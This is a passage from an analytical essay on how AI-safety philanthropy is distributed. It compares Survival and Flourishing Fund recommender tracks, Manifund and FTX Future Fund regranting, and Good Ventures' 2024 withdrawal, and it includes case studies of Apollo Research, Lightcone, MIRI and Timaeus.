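At least seven of Manifund's recipients also appeared on SFF's 2025 list, including Forethought, Lightcone, PIBBSS and the company behind AI Digest. These seven received about 35 per cent of Manifund's money for the cycle, so the two schemes were in part adding to the same organisations' budgets.

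### Which SFF track paid

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each track contributed to every recommendation, so its lists are the best evidence on whether different decision-makers made different choices. In the table, "one track only" excludes money from the simulated average recommender, which only averages other recommenders' views.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track (six people) | $11.78m (62%) | $14.97m (44%) |
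| Freedom track (three people) | $3.29m (17%) | $13.99m (41%) |
| Fairness track (three people) | $2.26m (12%) | $1.80m (5%) |
| Average recommender | $1.69m (9%) | $3.58m (10%) |
| Recipients with money from one track only | 54 of 80 | 33 of 88 |
| Share of all money those recipients got | 52% | 16% |
| Recipients with at least 90% from one track | 47 of 80 | 46 of 88 |
| Share of all money those recipients got | 67% | 42% |

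In 2025 each freedom recommender directed $4.7m on average, nearly twice as much as a main recommender and almost eight times as much as a fairness recommender. Of the 33 recipients with support from only one track, 19 had it from the freedom track, 11 from the main track and three from the fairness track. In 2024 the fairness track was the only supporter of nine recipients, including groups at Brown University, the University of Rhode Island and the University of California, Berkeley. University groups with an interest in social justice seem to have received less support when the fairness track's share of the money fell.

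Some of the largest awards came almost entirely from one track. In 2025, MIRI received $1,561,000 from the freedom recommenders and only $46,000 from the main track. PIBBSS received $1,002,000 and $12,000, respectively. These amounts alone don't establish that the three freedom recommenders saw value where the six main-track recommenders saw almost none.

Different grant amounts don't prove that two tracks disagree about a research group, because each dollar from one track lowers the value of the next dollar from any other. Suppose both tracks value the group's first dollar at 10, with the value falling in a straight line to zero at $1.5m. The main track has even better options and spends on those first, while the freedom track starts with the group and gives it $1m. The group's next dollar is then worth only 3.3. If the main track still has other uses for its money worth 4 per dollar, it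 gives the group nothing. The published table would show $1m from the freedom track and zero from the main track.

Two of the six main recommenders were MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. If they did not judge their own organisation, the main track's $46,000 reflects the opinions of at most four people.

Much of this money was also conditional. Most of MIRI's award and all but $20,000 of PIBBSS's were matching pledges, so the freedom recommenders' enthusiasm brought in that money only if outside donors gave too.

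Support from only one track is weak evidence that a recipient is unusual. The largest one-track awards in 2025 included $754,000 for SecureBio, an established biosecurity organisation, and $289,000 for the training programme MATS. The freedom track's third-largest award was $749,000 to a centre at the RAND Corporation, one of the best-known think tanks in the United States. That track was also the sole supporter of less familiar recipients, such as the Open Memetics Institute and the Odyssean Institute, most of which received $100,000 or less.

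Agent foundations is a better test because it has few possible funders and several small teams on the list. By a reasonable count, six teams or individuals working on it received $1.67m in 2025, or 5 per cent of the round. They were AFFINE, CORAL, Sam Eisenstat's research programme, and the researchers James Payor, John Wentworth and David Lorell. The main track supplied $634,000 of this and the freedom track $691,000. Both tracks funded all six, though one of AFFINE's two projects was funded only by the freedom track. This small theoretical agenda therefore had support from two panels and did not depend on a single champion.

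A year earlier, only Eisenstat's programme appeared on the list, with $103,000 from the freedom track. The increase may reflect who applied, or the larger budget. It may also be largely due to Soares and Bourgon joining the main track, since both are from MIRI, which did more than any other organisation to start agent foundations. None of the publicly named main recommenders of 2024 returned in 2025. If changing a few recommenders can multiply an agenda's funding sixteenfold, an applicant's chances depend heavily on the year they apply.

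The fall in one-track recipients between the two years is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because the recommenders had 81 per cent more money to give in 2025. They could therefore fund more of their second and third choices, which were often other people's favourites. A few thousand dollars from a second track is enough to turn a one-track recipient into a two-track one. The number of recipients that got at least 90 per cent of their money from one track hardly changed, though their share of the money fell.

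Speculation grants provide cleaner evidence of disagreement, because any excess over the later recommendation is money the panel thought had better uses. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 from speculators in 2024, when the panel recommended $53,000, and another $235,000 in 2025, when the panel recommended $85,000. At least one speculator evidently valued the institute much more than two different panels did. Seven recipients kept such an excess in each round, totalling $850,000 in 2024 and $590,000 in 2025. The Center for AI Safety was among them in 2025, so speculators also disagreed with the panel about how much a well-known organisation needed.

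SFF's range of causes appears to have narrowed over time. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI funding in the 2025 round between $28.2m and $30.6m, depending on how one counts organisations that do several kinds of work. Its author has the impression that earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk, general disaster resilience and research on which causes matter most, but the post has no comparable count for those years. Some organisations had also moved into AI, which would narrow the range of causes even if the recommenders' preferences had stayed the same.

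### What more money would buy

A grant list doesn't show what would have been funded with more money. After the 2025 round, the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used the recommenders' curves to calculate where a further $5m or $15m would have gone. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the results but leaves out most small sums.

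The extra money would mostly have gone to existing recipients. The awards in the $15m scenario add up to about $14.2m, and only about $1.4m of that would have gone through charities that received nothing in the original round. There are four such charities, including Manifund's, with $780,000, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, with $510,000. Among existing recipients, METR would have gained $1.21m, SecureBio $950,000 and the Center for AI Safety's political arm $840,000.

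This suggests that more of a bigger budget would go to SFF's existing grantees than to new ones, at least while the recommenders stay the same. The calculation understates new recipients somewhat. Some charities hold money for many separate projects, so an award through one of them could fund a project that had received nothing before. Most awards below $100,000 also appear only if they would cover at least a tenth of what the applicant requested.

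Funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew in 2026. SFF had planned to distribute $14m to $28m through the three tracks of its main round, and $20m to $40m in the whole year. The main round distributed $63.13m, more than twice the upper limit of its plan, largely because Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a donor. With two donors giving similar amounts, a project that one undervalues has a second chance if the other puts more trust in the recommenders who like it. SFF expected to announce its three theme rounds by the end of November. If they match the plan, they will fund additional causes with less than a fifth of the main round's total.

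Lightcone Commons has also decided the grants in its first round. Habryka, introducing the platform in *Lightcone Commons*, described the tail of Tallinn's past giving as very diverse, citing longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. Both examples are outside AI safety, which receives most of Tallinn's money.

### What the lists leave out

Grant lists omit nearly all rejected applicants. The Future Fund's open call is an exception, because the Fund reported receiving over 1,700 applications and funding 4 per cent of them. The first reviewers thought 43 per cent might deserve funding, and the Fund eventually supported 9 per cent of that group. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests totalling roughly $150m in 2023 and distributed $9.62m. Neither set of figures shows whether rejected applicants had stranger ideas than successful ones, which is what someone studying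 variety would most need to know.

A theory group might be missing from SFF's list for at least three reasons: it never applied, it failed to find a speculator, or it reached the panel and lost to other projects. Only the last would be evidence about the recommenders' preferences.

The recommenders' original curves would settle the question about MIRI and PIBBSS, because a curve shows how valuable a recommender thought the first dollar to an applicant would be, regardless of who else was funding it. SFF allows recommenders to publish their curves as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it. If even four or five recommenders from one round did so, outsiders could measure disagreement instead of guessing at it from final amounts.

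The lists also leave out private grants. The Future Fund's website listed only its public regrants, and SFF says its tables contain most, but not all, of its final recommendations. The total in SFF's 2025 table matches the announced amount, so any gap in that round is probably small. Privacy affects Manifund's list more, because Manifund sends sensitive requests elsewhere. Its list may therefore omit some unusual work, such as criticism of a powerful company or government.

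The names on a list can also be misleading, because many independent researchers receive their money through a charity. In SFF's 2025 round, Lightcone Infrastructure was due $1.31m for its own work and another $1.2m on behalf of two agent foundations researchers and two other projects. Sorting the grants by receiving charity would show one organisation with $2.5m and hide four separate pieces of work. Databases that combine lists, such as Manifund's *Trace*, which compiles AI safety grants from public sources, have to deal with this problem for every funder they include.

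SFF also lists almost every award as general support. A $548,000 award to METR could pay for established tests of AI models or for something its staff had never tried. Measuring how the money is spread across agendas would require knowing how each organisation spent its grant, which SFF's table doesn't show.

Grant lists also do not show what would have happened without the money. Apart Research appealed for support on Manifund because its funding was due to end in June 2025, and regrantors supplied $115,000 of the $135,000 it raised there. Its entry in the grant index would look the same whether that money saved the organization or other funders would have provided it anyway.

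## Did larger funders back the same recipients?

Other funders' records can help show whether a recipient needed the delegated money, which a grant list alone can't. A project that a central funder had already paid for probably didn't need the delegated grant to survive. If no central funder ever paid, the grant may have mattered a great deal, but that doesn't prove the delegates had unusual opinions.

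The table covers fourteen recipients chosen to contrast four situations, so the number in each does not show how common that situation is. The first eleven amounts are awards from the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the last three are grants from Manifund's regrantors. A dash in the last column means that the recipient's history with central funders is untraced, not that those funders refused to support it.

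| Recipient | Delegated money | Of which matching pledge | Central funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide support** | | | |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 | – |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 | Coefficient Giving is a backer |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $756,000 | $696,000 | – |
| **Limited access to the largest funder** | | | |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy paid in the past |
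| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | Open Philanthropy paid in the past |
| **Theoretical research** | | | |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | none | – |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | none | – |
| AFFINE (two projects) | $244,000 | none | – |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | none | – |
| James Payor | $202,000 | none | – |
| CORAL | $140,000 | none | – |
| **Early regrants** | | | |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | none | Open Philanthropy paid before the regrantors, and paid most |
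| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | none | Coefficient Giving paid later |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | none | Long-Term Future Fund paid later |

Only Apollo's history is complete enough to settle both who paid first and who paid most.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, started in May 2023 with eight people. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a startup grant of $1,535,480 that June. When Apollo asked Manifund's regrantors for money soon afterwards, it said on its Manifund account page, *Apollo Research*, that it also had about $500,000 in SFF speculation grants and less than $200,000 from smaller funders.

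Three regrantors, Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). That was about 13 per cent of the roughly $2.6m it had raised by then, of which Open Philanthropy had supplied about 60 per cent.

So the regrantors helped Apollo grow faster, but they didn't discover it or keep it running, since it already had enough money to employ its existing team for about a year. Apollo wanted to fill three positions that no other funder had covered, and it estimated the full cost of an employee at about $200,000 a year. At that rate, $335,000 pays for one employee for about 20 months.

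Apollo also said that several funders had assumed someone else would fill its whole funding gap, or had given less because they expected others to give more. A popular new organisation might therefore still be short of money. A regrantor who funds a project without guessing what others will give can be useful even when everybody agrees that the project is good.

Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research another $2,178,700 in May 2024 (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research*, 2024). Its two grants total eleven times what the regrantors gave. Manifund calls this regrant less exciting than some of its others because Apollo had already received $2m. It still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo's company raised about $20m in 2026. That estimate reflects how well Apollo has done since the regrants rather than how much it needed them.

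Other recipients got money through Manifund before larger funders backed them. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year when Manifund's grants gave it its first outside funding. The grants let its founder spend less time on paid consulting. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and has received money from Coefficient Giving. Neuronpedia, which builds interpretability tools, also got its first funding from Manifund's regrantors, and later won grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Timaeus, a research group that regrantors helped to start, followed a similar path.

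Regrantors joined a central funder in backing Apollo, but they backed ChinaTalk and Neuronpedia before a central funder did, so they could have found something new in those two cases. A simple comparison of grant lists would count all three as overlap.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. In June 2024, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and would not enter new causes by default. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area.

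Even a cut of that size can matter a lot to small schemes. Ten per cent of what Coefficient Giving's two main AI and catastrophic-risk funds gave in 2025 would be about $41m, roughly what SFF and Manifund together moved that year. The actual cut was probably much smaller, since 10 per cent was an upper limit and the budget was lower in 2024.

Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. Its leaders had too little time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It expected to leave some very good opportunities unfunded and hoped that other donors would support them.

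Neither organisation published a list of the areas or grantees affected, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Alexander Berger, who announced the change for Open Philanthropy in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), gave the example of research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. His staff had wanted to explore this area, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Because the professional grantmakers and their donor disagreed, the absence of central grants in this area is weak evidence of what the grantmakers thought.

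Moskovitz explained his reasons in the discussion under Berger's post. He generally thought the areas he was leaving were valuable in expectation. But each one used up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress. He also felt responsible for grantees he could not know personally. He had first tried to remove only the troublesome grants, but that failed because he could not predict well enough, when he approved a grant, how it would turn out. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough.

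Moskovitz objected, among other things, to the rationality community, the loose network around the LessWrong forum. Its members try to judge an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who holds it. Moskovitz thought that in practice this brought in people with fringe views, and he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community even if its overall effect was good. Habryka replied that the policy looked more like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions than a choice of priorities. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, could no longer get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, which was still a priority.

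The effects probably went beyond the areas Good Ventures had formally dropped. Berger said his staff would set a higher bar for any grant likely to take up the donors' limited attention. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had made some people more cautious, although he had not intended this.

Good Ventures has since loosened some of its restrictions. In an October 2025 update, Berger wrote that it was open to work on digital minds again. It would also consider, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. A recipient that looked unfundable in 2024 may therefore have had access to Good Ventures' money by 2026.

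In October 2023 Becker gave Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, $7,200 through Manifund to cover five weeks of work. A year later Long founded the research group Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Both rely on their own staff to choose grants. The early regrant may have been important to Long, but central funders supplied much of the later money.

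### How one donor's money displaces another's

Donors have a reason to give late, unlike investors, who want to be early because early money buys a larger share of a company. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that a donor who lets others pay first has more left for the things that only they care about. Grantmakers call it "funging", from "fungible", when money given to a project displaces money that someone else would have given.

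Two donors can agree about which projects deserve funding and still have no recipients in common. Suppose a mainstream lab needs $8m and a controversial forum needs $2m. A central donor has $8m and a flexible donor has $2m. Both think that both projects deserve full funding, but the central donor has decided not to fund the forum. If the flexible donor knows this, it should give all its money to the forum and leave the lab to the central donor, so that both projects are fully funded.

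Now suppose that the flexible donor ignores the central donor and splits the $2m in proportion to the projects' needs, with $1.6m for the lab and $400,000 for the forum. The central donor then has to give the lab only $6.4m, and it spends the other $1.6m on something else it approves of. The lab is no better off, the forum is $1.6m short, and the flexible donor's grant to the lab has in effect enlarged the central donor's budget for other work.

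*SFF is very suboptimal*, by a 2026 recommender, says that Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and instead fund good projects that it won't support. This arrangement makes the delegates' preferences look more different from those of central funders than they are. The delegated money also does more good than it would by duplicating central grants, because it keeps the forum running. But both effects come from the donor having fewer restrictions, so one employee with $2m and the same freedom would have produced the same list as a panel of twelve.

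The same recommender complained that SFF's panels pay too little attention to displacement. The software does not make it prominent, and nobody trains recommenders to think about it. If that is right, SFF's lists include both grants that deliberately fill gaps and grants that partly replace Good Ventures' money.

The awards to FAR.AI and GovAI may show some gap-filling. SFF's simulated average recommender supplied 74 per cent of FAR.AI's award and 57 per cent of GovAI's, compared with about 10 per cent of the whole round. This would happen if many recommenders rated an organisation fairly well but spent their own shares on groups with fewer other sources of funding, but it would also happen if they just thought the organisation was fairly good. METR doesn't fit the pattern, since real recommenders directed 86 per cent of its award.

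Matching pledges give SFF some protection against displacement, in which other donors give less because SFF has given. If a grantee loses outside money, it may also lose part of the match, so other donors have less reason to hold back than they would with an ordinary grant. Of the combined $2.22m that SFF awarded to METR, FAR.AI and GovAI, $1.84m was in matching pledges and the rest was in speculation grants.

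Displacement can also keep a central funder away. Moskovitz said he would prefer that the smaller animal-welfare areas be led by someone who felt strongly about them, and he hoped other donors would support everything he had dropped. The more reliably SFF funds such groups, the less reason Good Ventures has to return. If SFF had refused them too, some might have closed, but Good Ventures might also have reconsidered a few. Good Ventures' decision not to fund a group is therefore imperfect evidence that it never would have.

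### Lightcone and MIRI

Lightcone is the clearest case in the sample of regrantors filling a gap left by larger funders. Two of the four Manifund regrantors who supported it mentioned its trouble with other funders. Lauren Mangla wrote that it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects", and Thomas Larsen wrote that many of the usual places could not fund it, according to Manifund. Both also admired its work, but even with an ordinary opinion of Lightcone they could have concluded that their money would go further there than at an organisation that larger funders already supported.

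Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with successful past support for LessWrong and MIRI, among others. But its staff had refused to fund some of Lightcone's work even before Good Ventures withdrew. By Habryka's account, they told him in about 2023, after six months of delay, that they would fund nothing at Lightcone except LessWrong. That ruled out Lightspeed Grants, which he got the strong sense they considered a waste of time and money.

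Lightcone's exclusion therefore had two causes. The staff's refusal to support Lightspeed looks like a real difference of opinion, although Habryka suspected they never properly considered the request. The later refusal to fund Lightcone at all came from the donor. SFF's $1.31m award was for Lightcone's general costs, so it is impossible to tell how much of it replaced support the staff would have liked to continue.

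By 2026 the separation was less strict, since Moskovitz was one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. The platform fee is payment for a service, not a grant, but his participation suggests that he no longer wanted to avoid every connection with Lightcone.

MIRI has turned from mathematical research to policy and public communication, and now argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Good Ventures published no list, so it is unclear whether MIRI lost access because of its ties to the rationality community, its policy position or a judgement that its work was less useful.

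The donor's own aims may also explain SFF's support. According to Manifund, Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. MIRI wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, which is close to what he asks recommenders to look for. The freedom recommenders supplied nearly all of MIRI's award, so they evidently thought well of it, but they were working to Tallinn's goals.

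### Theorists

A real difference in taste is most likely to show up among the six theoretical recipients. Their $1.67m included no matching pledges, which made up most of the money for METR, FAR.AI and GovAI. Speculators had approved $630,000 for them before the main round finished. They had approved $210,000 for Payor, slightly more than the panel later recommended.

Access to other funders could still explain part of this. Three of the six awards went to individuals, a group the Long-Term Future Fund used to support before cutting back sharply in 2025. A theorist who applied to SFF that year could rely much less on the most obvious alternative funder, regardless of what central grantmakers thought of the research.

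The charities that handle the money may matter too. Wentworth and Lorell received their SFF awards through Lightcone, and half of the Eisenstat programme's award went through MIRI. If Good Ventures would not pay Lightcone, a central grant to Wentworth or Lorell would have needed a different charity. A keen grantmaker could find one, but having to do so would give a hesitant grantmaker another reason to say no. Routing grants through charities could also hide earlier central support, for instance if a funder recorded a grant for the Eisenstat programme under MIRI.

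The timing is better evidence of taste. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held its 2024 round in the second half of that year, after Good Ventures had announced its withdrawal. The restrictions were in place for both the 2024 and 2025 rounds, so they can't by themselves explain why SFF's support for agent foundations grew so much in 2025. The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund may have sent more applicants to SFF, but the arrival of two recommenders from MIRI remains a plausible reason for the growth.

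None of this shows that Open Philanthropy's staff disliked the work. Habryka listed decision theory, which is close to agent foundations, among the neglected questions that had attracted donors such as Tallinn to the field. He also said that Open Philanthropy had at times supported programmes of this kind. The best evidence of disagreement would be a refusal based on the research itself and made before June 2024, because staff were freer then to recommend what they liked.

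Delegation doesn't necessarily free a donor from the concerns that led Good Ventures to withdraw. During the 2024 discussion, someone suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent regrantor and disclaim responsibility for any strange grants. Moskovitz said that he had once proposed this himself and that his team had rightly called it naive. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin years later, although Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin.

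He still joined SFF as a donor in 2026. That October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth, calling his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept an earlier speculation grant, but the donors would not pay the rest because they objected to his statements, not his research.

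## What the regranting programmes reported about their own results

Other funders' records show who paid for a project and when, but seldom whether those funders had heard of it earlier or what they thought of it. The staff of a regranting programme know more about this because they see every proposal before the money goes out. However, they are assessing their own programme, and donors usually see the assessment.

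### The Future Fund's assessment

About four months into the programme, the staff of the FTX Future Fund compared seven outcomes with what they had expected.

| Aim | Verdict | Reasons the staff gave |
|---|---|---|
| Find projects they did not know of | Better than expected | Most regrants were new to them and seemed about as good as their other grants |
| Launch new projects | Promising, too early to tell | Founders had impressive records but little new work to show yet |
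| Bring in new people | Promising, too early to tell | Many small grants paid for study and career changes |
| Avoid wasting money | Better than expected, but early | They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value |
| Avoid harmful grants | Better than expected | Few proposals looked harmful |
| Avoid quarrels over who got a budget | Better than expected | Little drama, partly thanks to careful planning |
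| Save staff time | About as expected | Less than half the time per dollar that the open call took |

Two of these findings bear on whether regranting widened the range of work. The staff said that a majority of the regrants would not otherwise have come to their attention. They also said that, for about 80 per cent of the money, they would probably have been happy to make the grant without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that the regrantors found many new projects but disagreed with the staff fairly little. Without the regrantors, the Fund might still have missed some of the grants its staff would have been happy to make, since they could not approve projects they had never heard of.

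The two figures are hard to combine because one is a number of grants and the other is measured in dollars. About $6m of the $31m fell outside the 80 per cent. If that was one $5m grant and one $1m grant, the staff agreed with nearly every grant the regrantors made. But the 110 grants below $50,000 came to only about $2m, so the staff could have had doubts about all of them and still reported 80 per cent. The staff did not publish the number of grants they would have refused, which would have settled this.

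The staff cited the 80 per cent figure as evidence that regrantors were not wasting money, which treats agreement with the staff as success. If the regrantors had spent half their budgets on harmless ideas that the staff thought were wrong, the programme would have scored worse on this measure but funded a wider range of work.

The programme's rules also increased the number of discoveries. When the Future Fund announced the programme, it told regrantors it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported routinely, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

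Some of the regrantors' influence would not appear in any grant list. One regrantor told staff the main value of the role had been learning to encourage people to start projects, even when a different funder suited them better.

### The open call

The staff were less pleased with the open call, in which they funded 4 per cent of applications. They had hoped to attract sympathetic outsiders, such as technology founders who had read about threats to humanity's future but never worked on them. But most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked in the Fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community.

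This was a weak test of whether outsiders would apply. The call was open for three weeks, and one commenter doubted that someone with a full-time job and few contacts could develop a fundable idea in that time. Another commenter, who already had links to effective altruism, first heard of the Fund in mid-April, after the call had closed.

The staff did not report how many regrant recipients came from outside the community, so it is unclear whether regranting was any better at reaching outsiders. A recipient can be unknown to a foundation's staff and still be a friend of several regrantors.

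The open call also brought in proposals that the staff said they might not otherwise have considered, including Lionel Levine's alignment research and work on protective equipment and on sterilising pathogens. There were about as many of these as the staff had expected in biosecurity, but fewer than expected in other areas.

The clearest disadvantage of the other approach was the staff time it took. Regranting needed less than half as much staff time per dollar and, because regrants were smaller on average, at most a quarter as much per grant. These figures seem to leave out the regrantors' own hours. If a hundred regrantors each spent 20 hours, that would add roughly a year of full-time work. Much of the saving comes from moving the work to other people, though this may still suit a foundation with too few staff.

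### The review that never appeared

The Fund was unusually well placed to produce better evidence, because it had partly randomized who got a budget and who could only recommend grants. Comparing the two groups would have shown how funding changes when similar people can make grants themselves instead of only recommending them. If the budget holders had funded stranger work than staff approved from the recommenders, that would have been good evidence that it matters who makes the decision as well as who searches for projects.

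The commenter who suggested using the randomization also proposed comparing open-call applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed. The two groups should be similar apart from the funding, so later differences between them would show what the grants achieved. Many applicants probably failed narrowly, since the Fund rejected 82 per cent of the applications that its first reviewers thought deserved fairly close consideration.

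The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022 (Beckstead et al., *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, 2022), a month after their planned review was due to start. Neither they nor the regrantors appear to have since published the review or any analysis of the randomization.

Later accounts deal with other matters. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is a recipient's account of waiting for the bankrupt FTX to ask for the return of a regrant that had paid for finding or training research analysts. In 2026 Young was still asking others what had gone wrong.

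Someone with the Fund's records might still be able to do the analysis, and enough time has passed to judge many of the projects. But the collapse would complicate it, because some recipients lost promised money or faced demands for repayment, which could make the grants look less useful than they otherwise would.

### Manifund's first year

At the end of 2023, Manifund reviewed its first year and scored its five large regrantors 7 out of 10 and its eleven small ones 8 out of 10. The large regrantors shared $1.4m and initiated five grants, while the small ones shared $400,000 and initiated eleven. The small regrantors therefore initiated nearly eight times as many grants per dollar, although this doesn't measure the quality of the grants.

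Manifund's explanation was that its donor had chosen well-known people with excellent judgement, but they were busy, and a budget of $400,000 was not enough to make them spend much time looking for projects. Evan Hubinger, who made nine grants, was the exception. The large regrantors left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year. Several recommendations then arrived together, and Manifund had to refuse two that it would normally have approved. It doubted that the best opportunities had all arisen in December.

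Halfway through, the anonymous donor thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund was also fairly happy with them, but admitted that it could not easily judge people it had appointed for knowing more than it did. It said that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge had assessed it, the money would not otherwise have come (or not as quickly), or it was an obviously good grant of the kind the Long-Term Future Fund would make. Under the last condition, a grant counts as a success because a central funder would have made it too, so a programme could pass this test without widening the range of work funded.

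### Good and bad fits

Manifund later published a more critical review, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025). Richardson, a new member of staff, called it his low-confidence hot takes. He picked three regrants he liked and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme.

His favourites were the first grants to Timaeus, the support for ChinaTalk, and $9,000 for Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research. The survey's funding shows how a small regrant can bring a project to a central funder's attention. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd quickly paid for a basic version. An Open Philanthropy staff member then saw Manifund's post about the proposal, and the foundation added $5,000. The finished survey drew less attention than the previous year's, and Nanda was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good.

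Joel Becker, one of the regrantors who funded ChinaTalk, wrote that philanthropists avoided China partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. If he was right, some of them may have known about ChinaTalk and still not funded it.

The regrants that Richardson thought fitted badly were much larger:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a confidential test of AI abilities. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson feared that such tests help companies to train more capable models.
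- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which he heads. Richardson thought donors who valued Hendrycks' own projects could fund the centre directly, and that a regrantor's budget was for finding other people's work.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group working on risk management. Richardson worried that it was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle.

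Together these came to $550,000, nearly three times what the three favourites received. In the same review, Chen called some of the recipients amazing but thought that other funders already knew how good they were. He wanted regrants to resemble early investments in undervalued people.

SaferAI may have been a better fit than this suggests. Gleave replied that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money, which greatly reduced its options, and that it was one of very few policy groups in the European Union to have gained any traction. This is a stronger argument for delegated funding than an organisation's age or size. Hendrycks also objected, because his platform had been open for only two weeks. He suggested that Manifund judge him on a similar earlier grant for WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. In 2026 Manifund listed WMDP among its greatest successes.

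Manifund deserves credit for criticising its own regrantors in public while asking donors for more money. But Richardson chose all six cases after the fact, and he admitted that he was not well placed to judge the research behind his leading example.

### Timaeus

The example of Timaeus is the best evidence that regranting helped a new research agenda. Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. This work draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and at first focused on "phase transitions", moments when a network's internal organisation changes abruptly.

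The founders asked for six months' funding to find out whether the agenda was viable. They said in their Manifund proposal that they had secured no other money but had applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Hubinger, who had mentored one of the founders, Jesse Hoogland, gave $100,000. Three other regrantors added about $43,000.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
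| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,000 |
| From 2024 | Donors on Manifund, second request | $81,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Timaeus' successor | $160m, partly conditional |

The regrantors funded Timaeus first, and SFF gave it three times as much within months. Hoogland told Manifund that the early money let the team start months sooner, and that he was fairly sure the public support helped with later applications. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. If so, the regrants gave Timaeus an earlier start and some security, but its research agenda might have survived without them.

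Other funders had also noticed Timaeus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a $20,000 speculation grant to the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory, which the Timaeus team had run, and a separate Lightspeed award of $50,900 for developmental interpretability. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" in which the regrantors all thought Timaeus was obviously good but each waited for someone else to pay. Few of the people deciding seem to have disagreed about the idea, even though it was new.

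Open Philanthropy's first recorded payment to Timaeus, listed in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), came about 17 months after the regrants. This timing is consistent with the hope that regrantors reach projects before a central funder does, but it doesn't show whether the foundation's staff had missed Timaeus, turned it down or wanted to see results first.

By 2024 Timaeus' founders had found sharp transitions in small models, but larger models developed in more gradual stages, which was not quite what they had predicted. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems. Gleave praised the team and said another research group had taken up similar work. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and said he did not understand the theory well enough to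 judge its prospects.

Timaeus received $80,680 of the $670,000. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that it had dropped one of its four proposed projects and had never built the detector for hidden behaviour that a second called for, but that ideas from the other two had gone into later papers. By then Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research.

### The case to donors in 2026

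Resolution's grant became the centre of Manifund's fundraising. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a company and asks what its first backers would have earned. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160m and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023:

(0.2 × $160m) / $599,700 ≈ 53.

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6m, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date, which Manifund puts at $5.2m. The method treats each year's fundraising as a single sale of shares and assumes Timaeus sold the same percentage stake each time.

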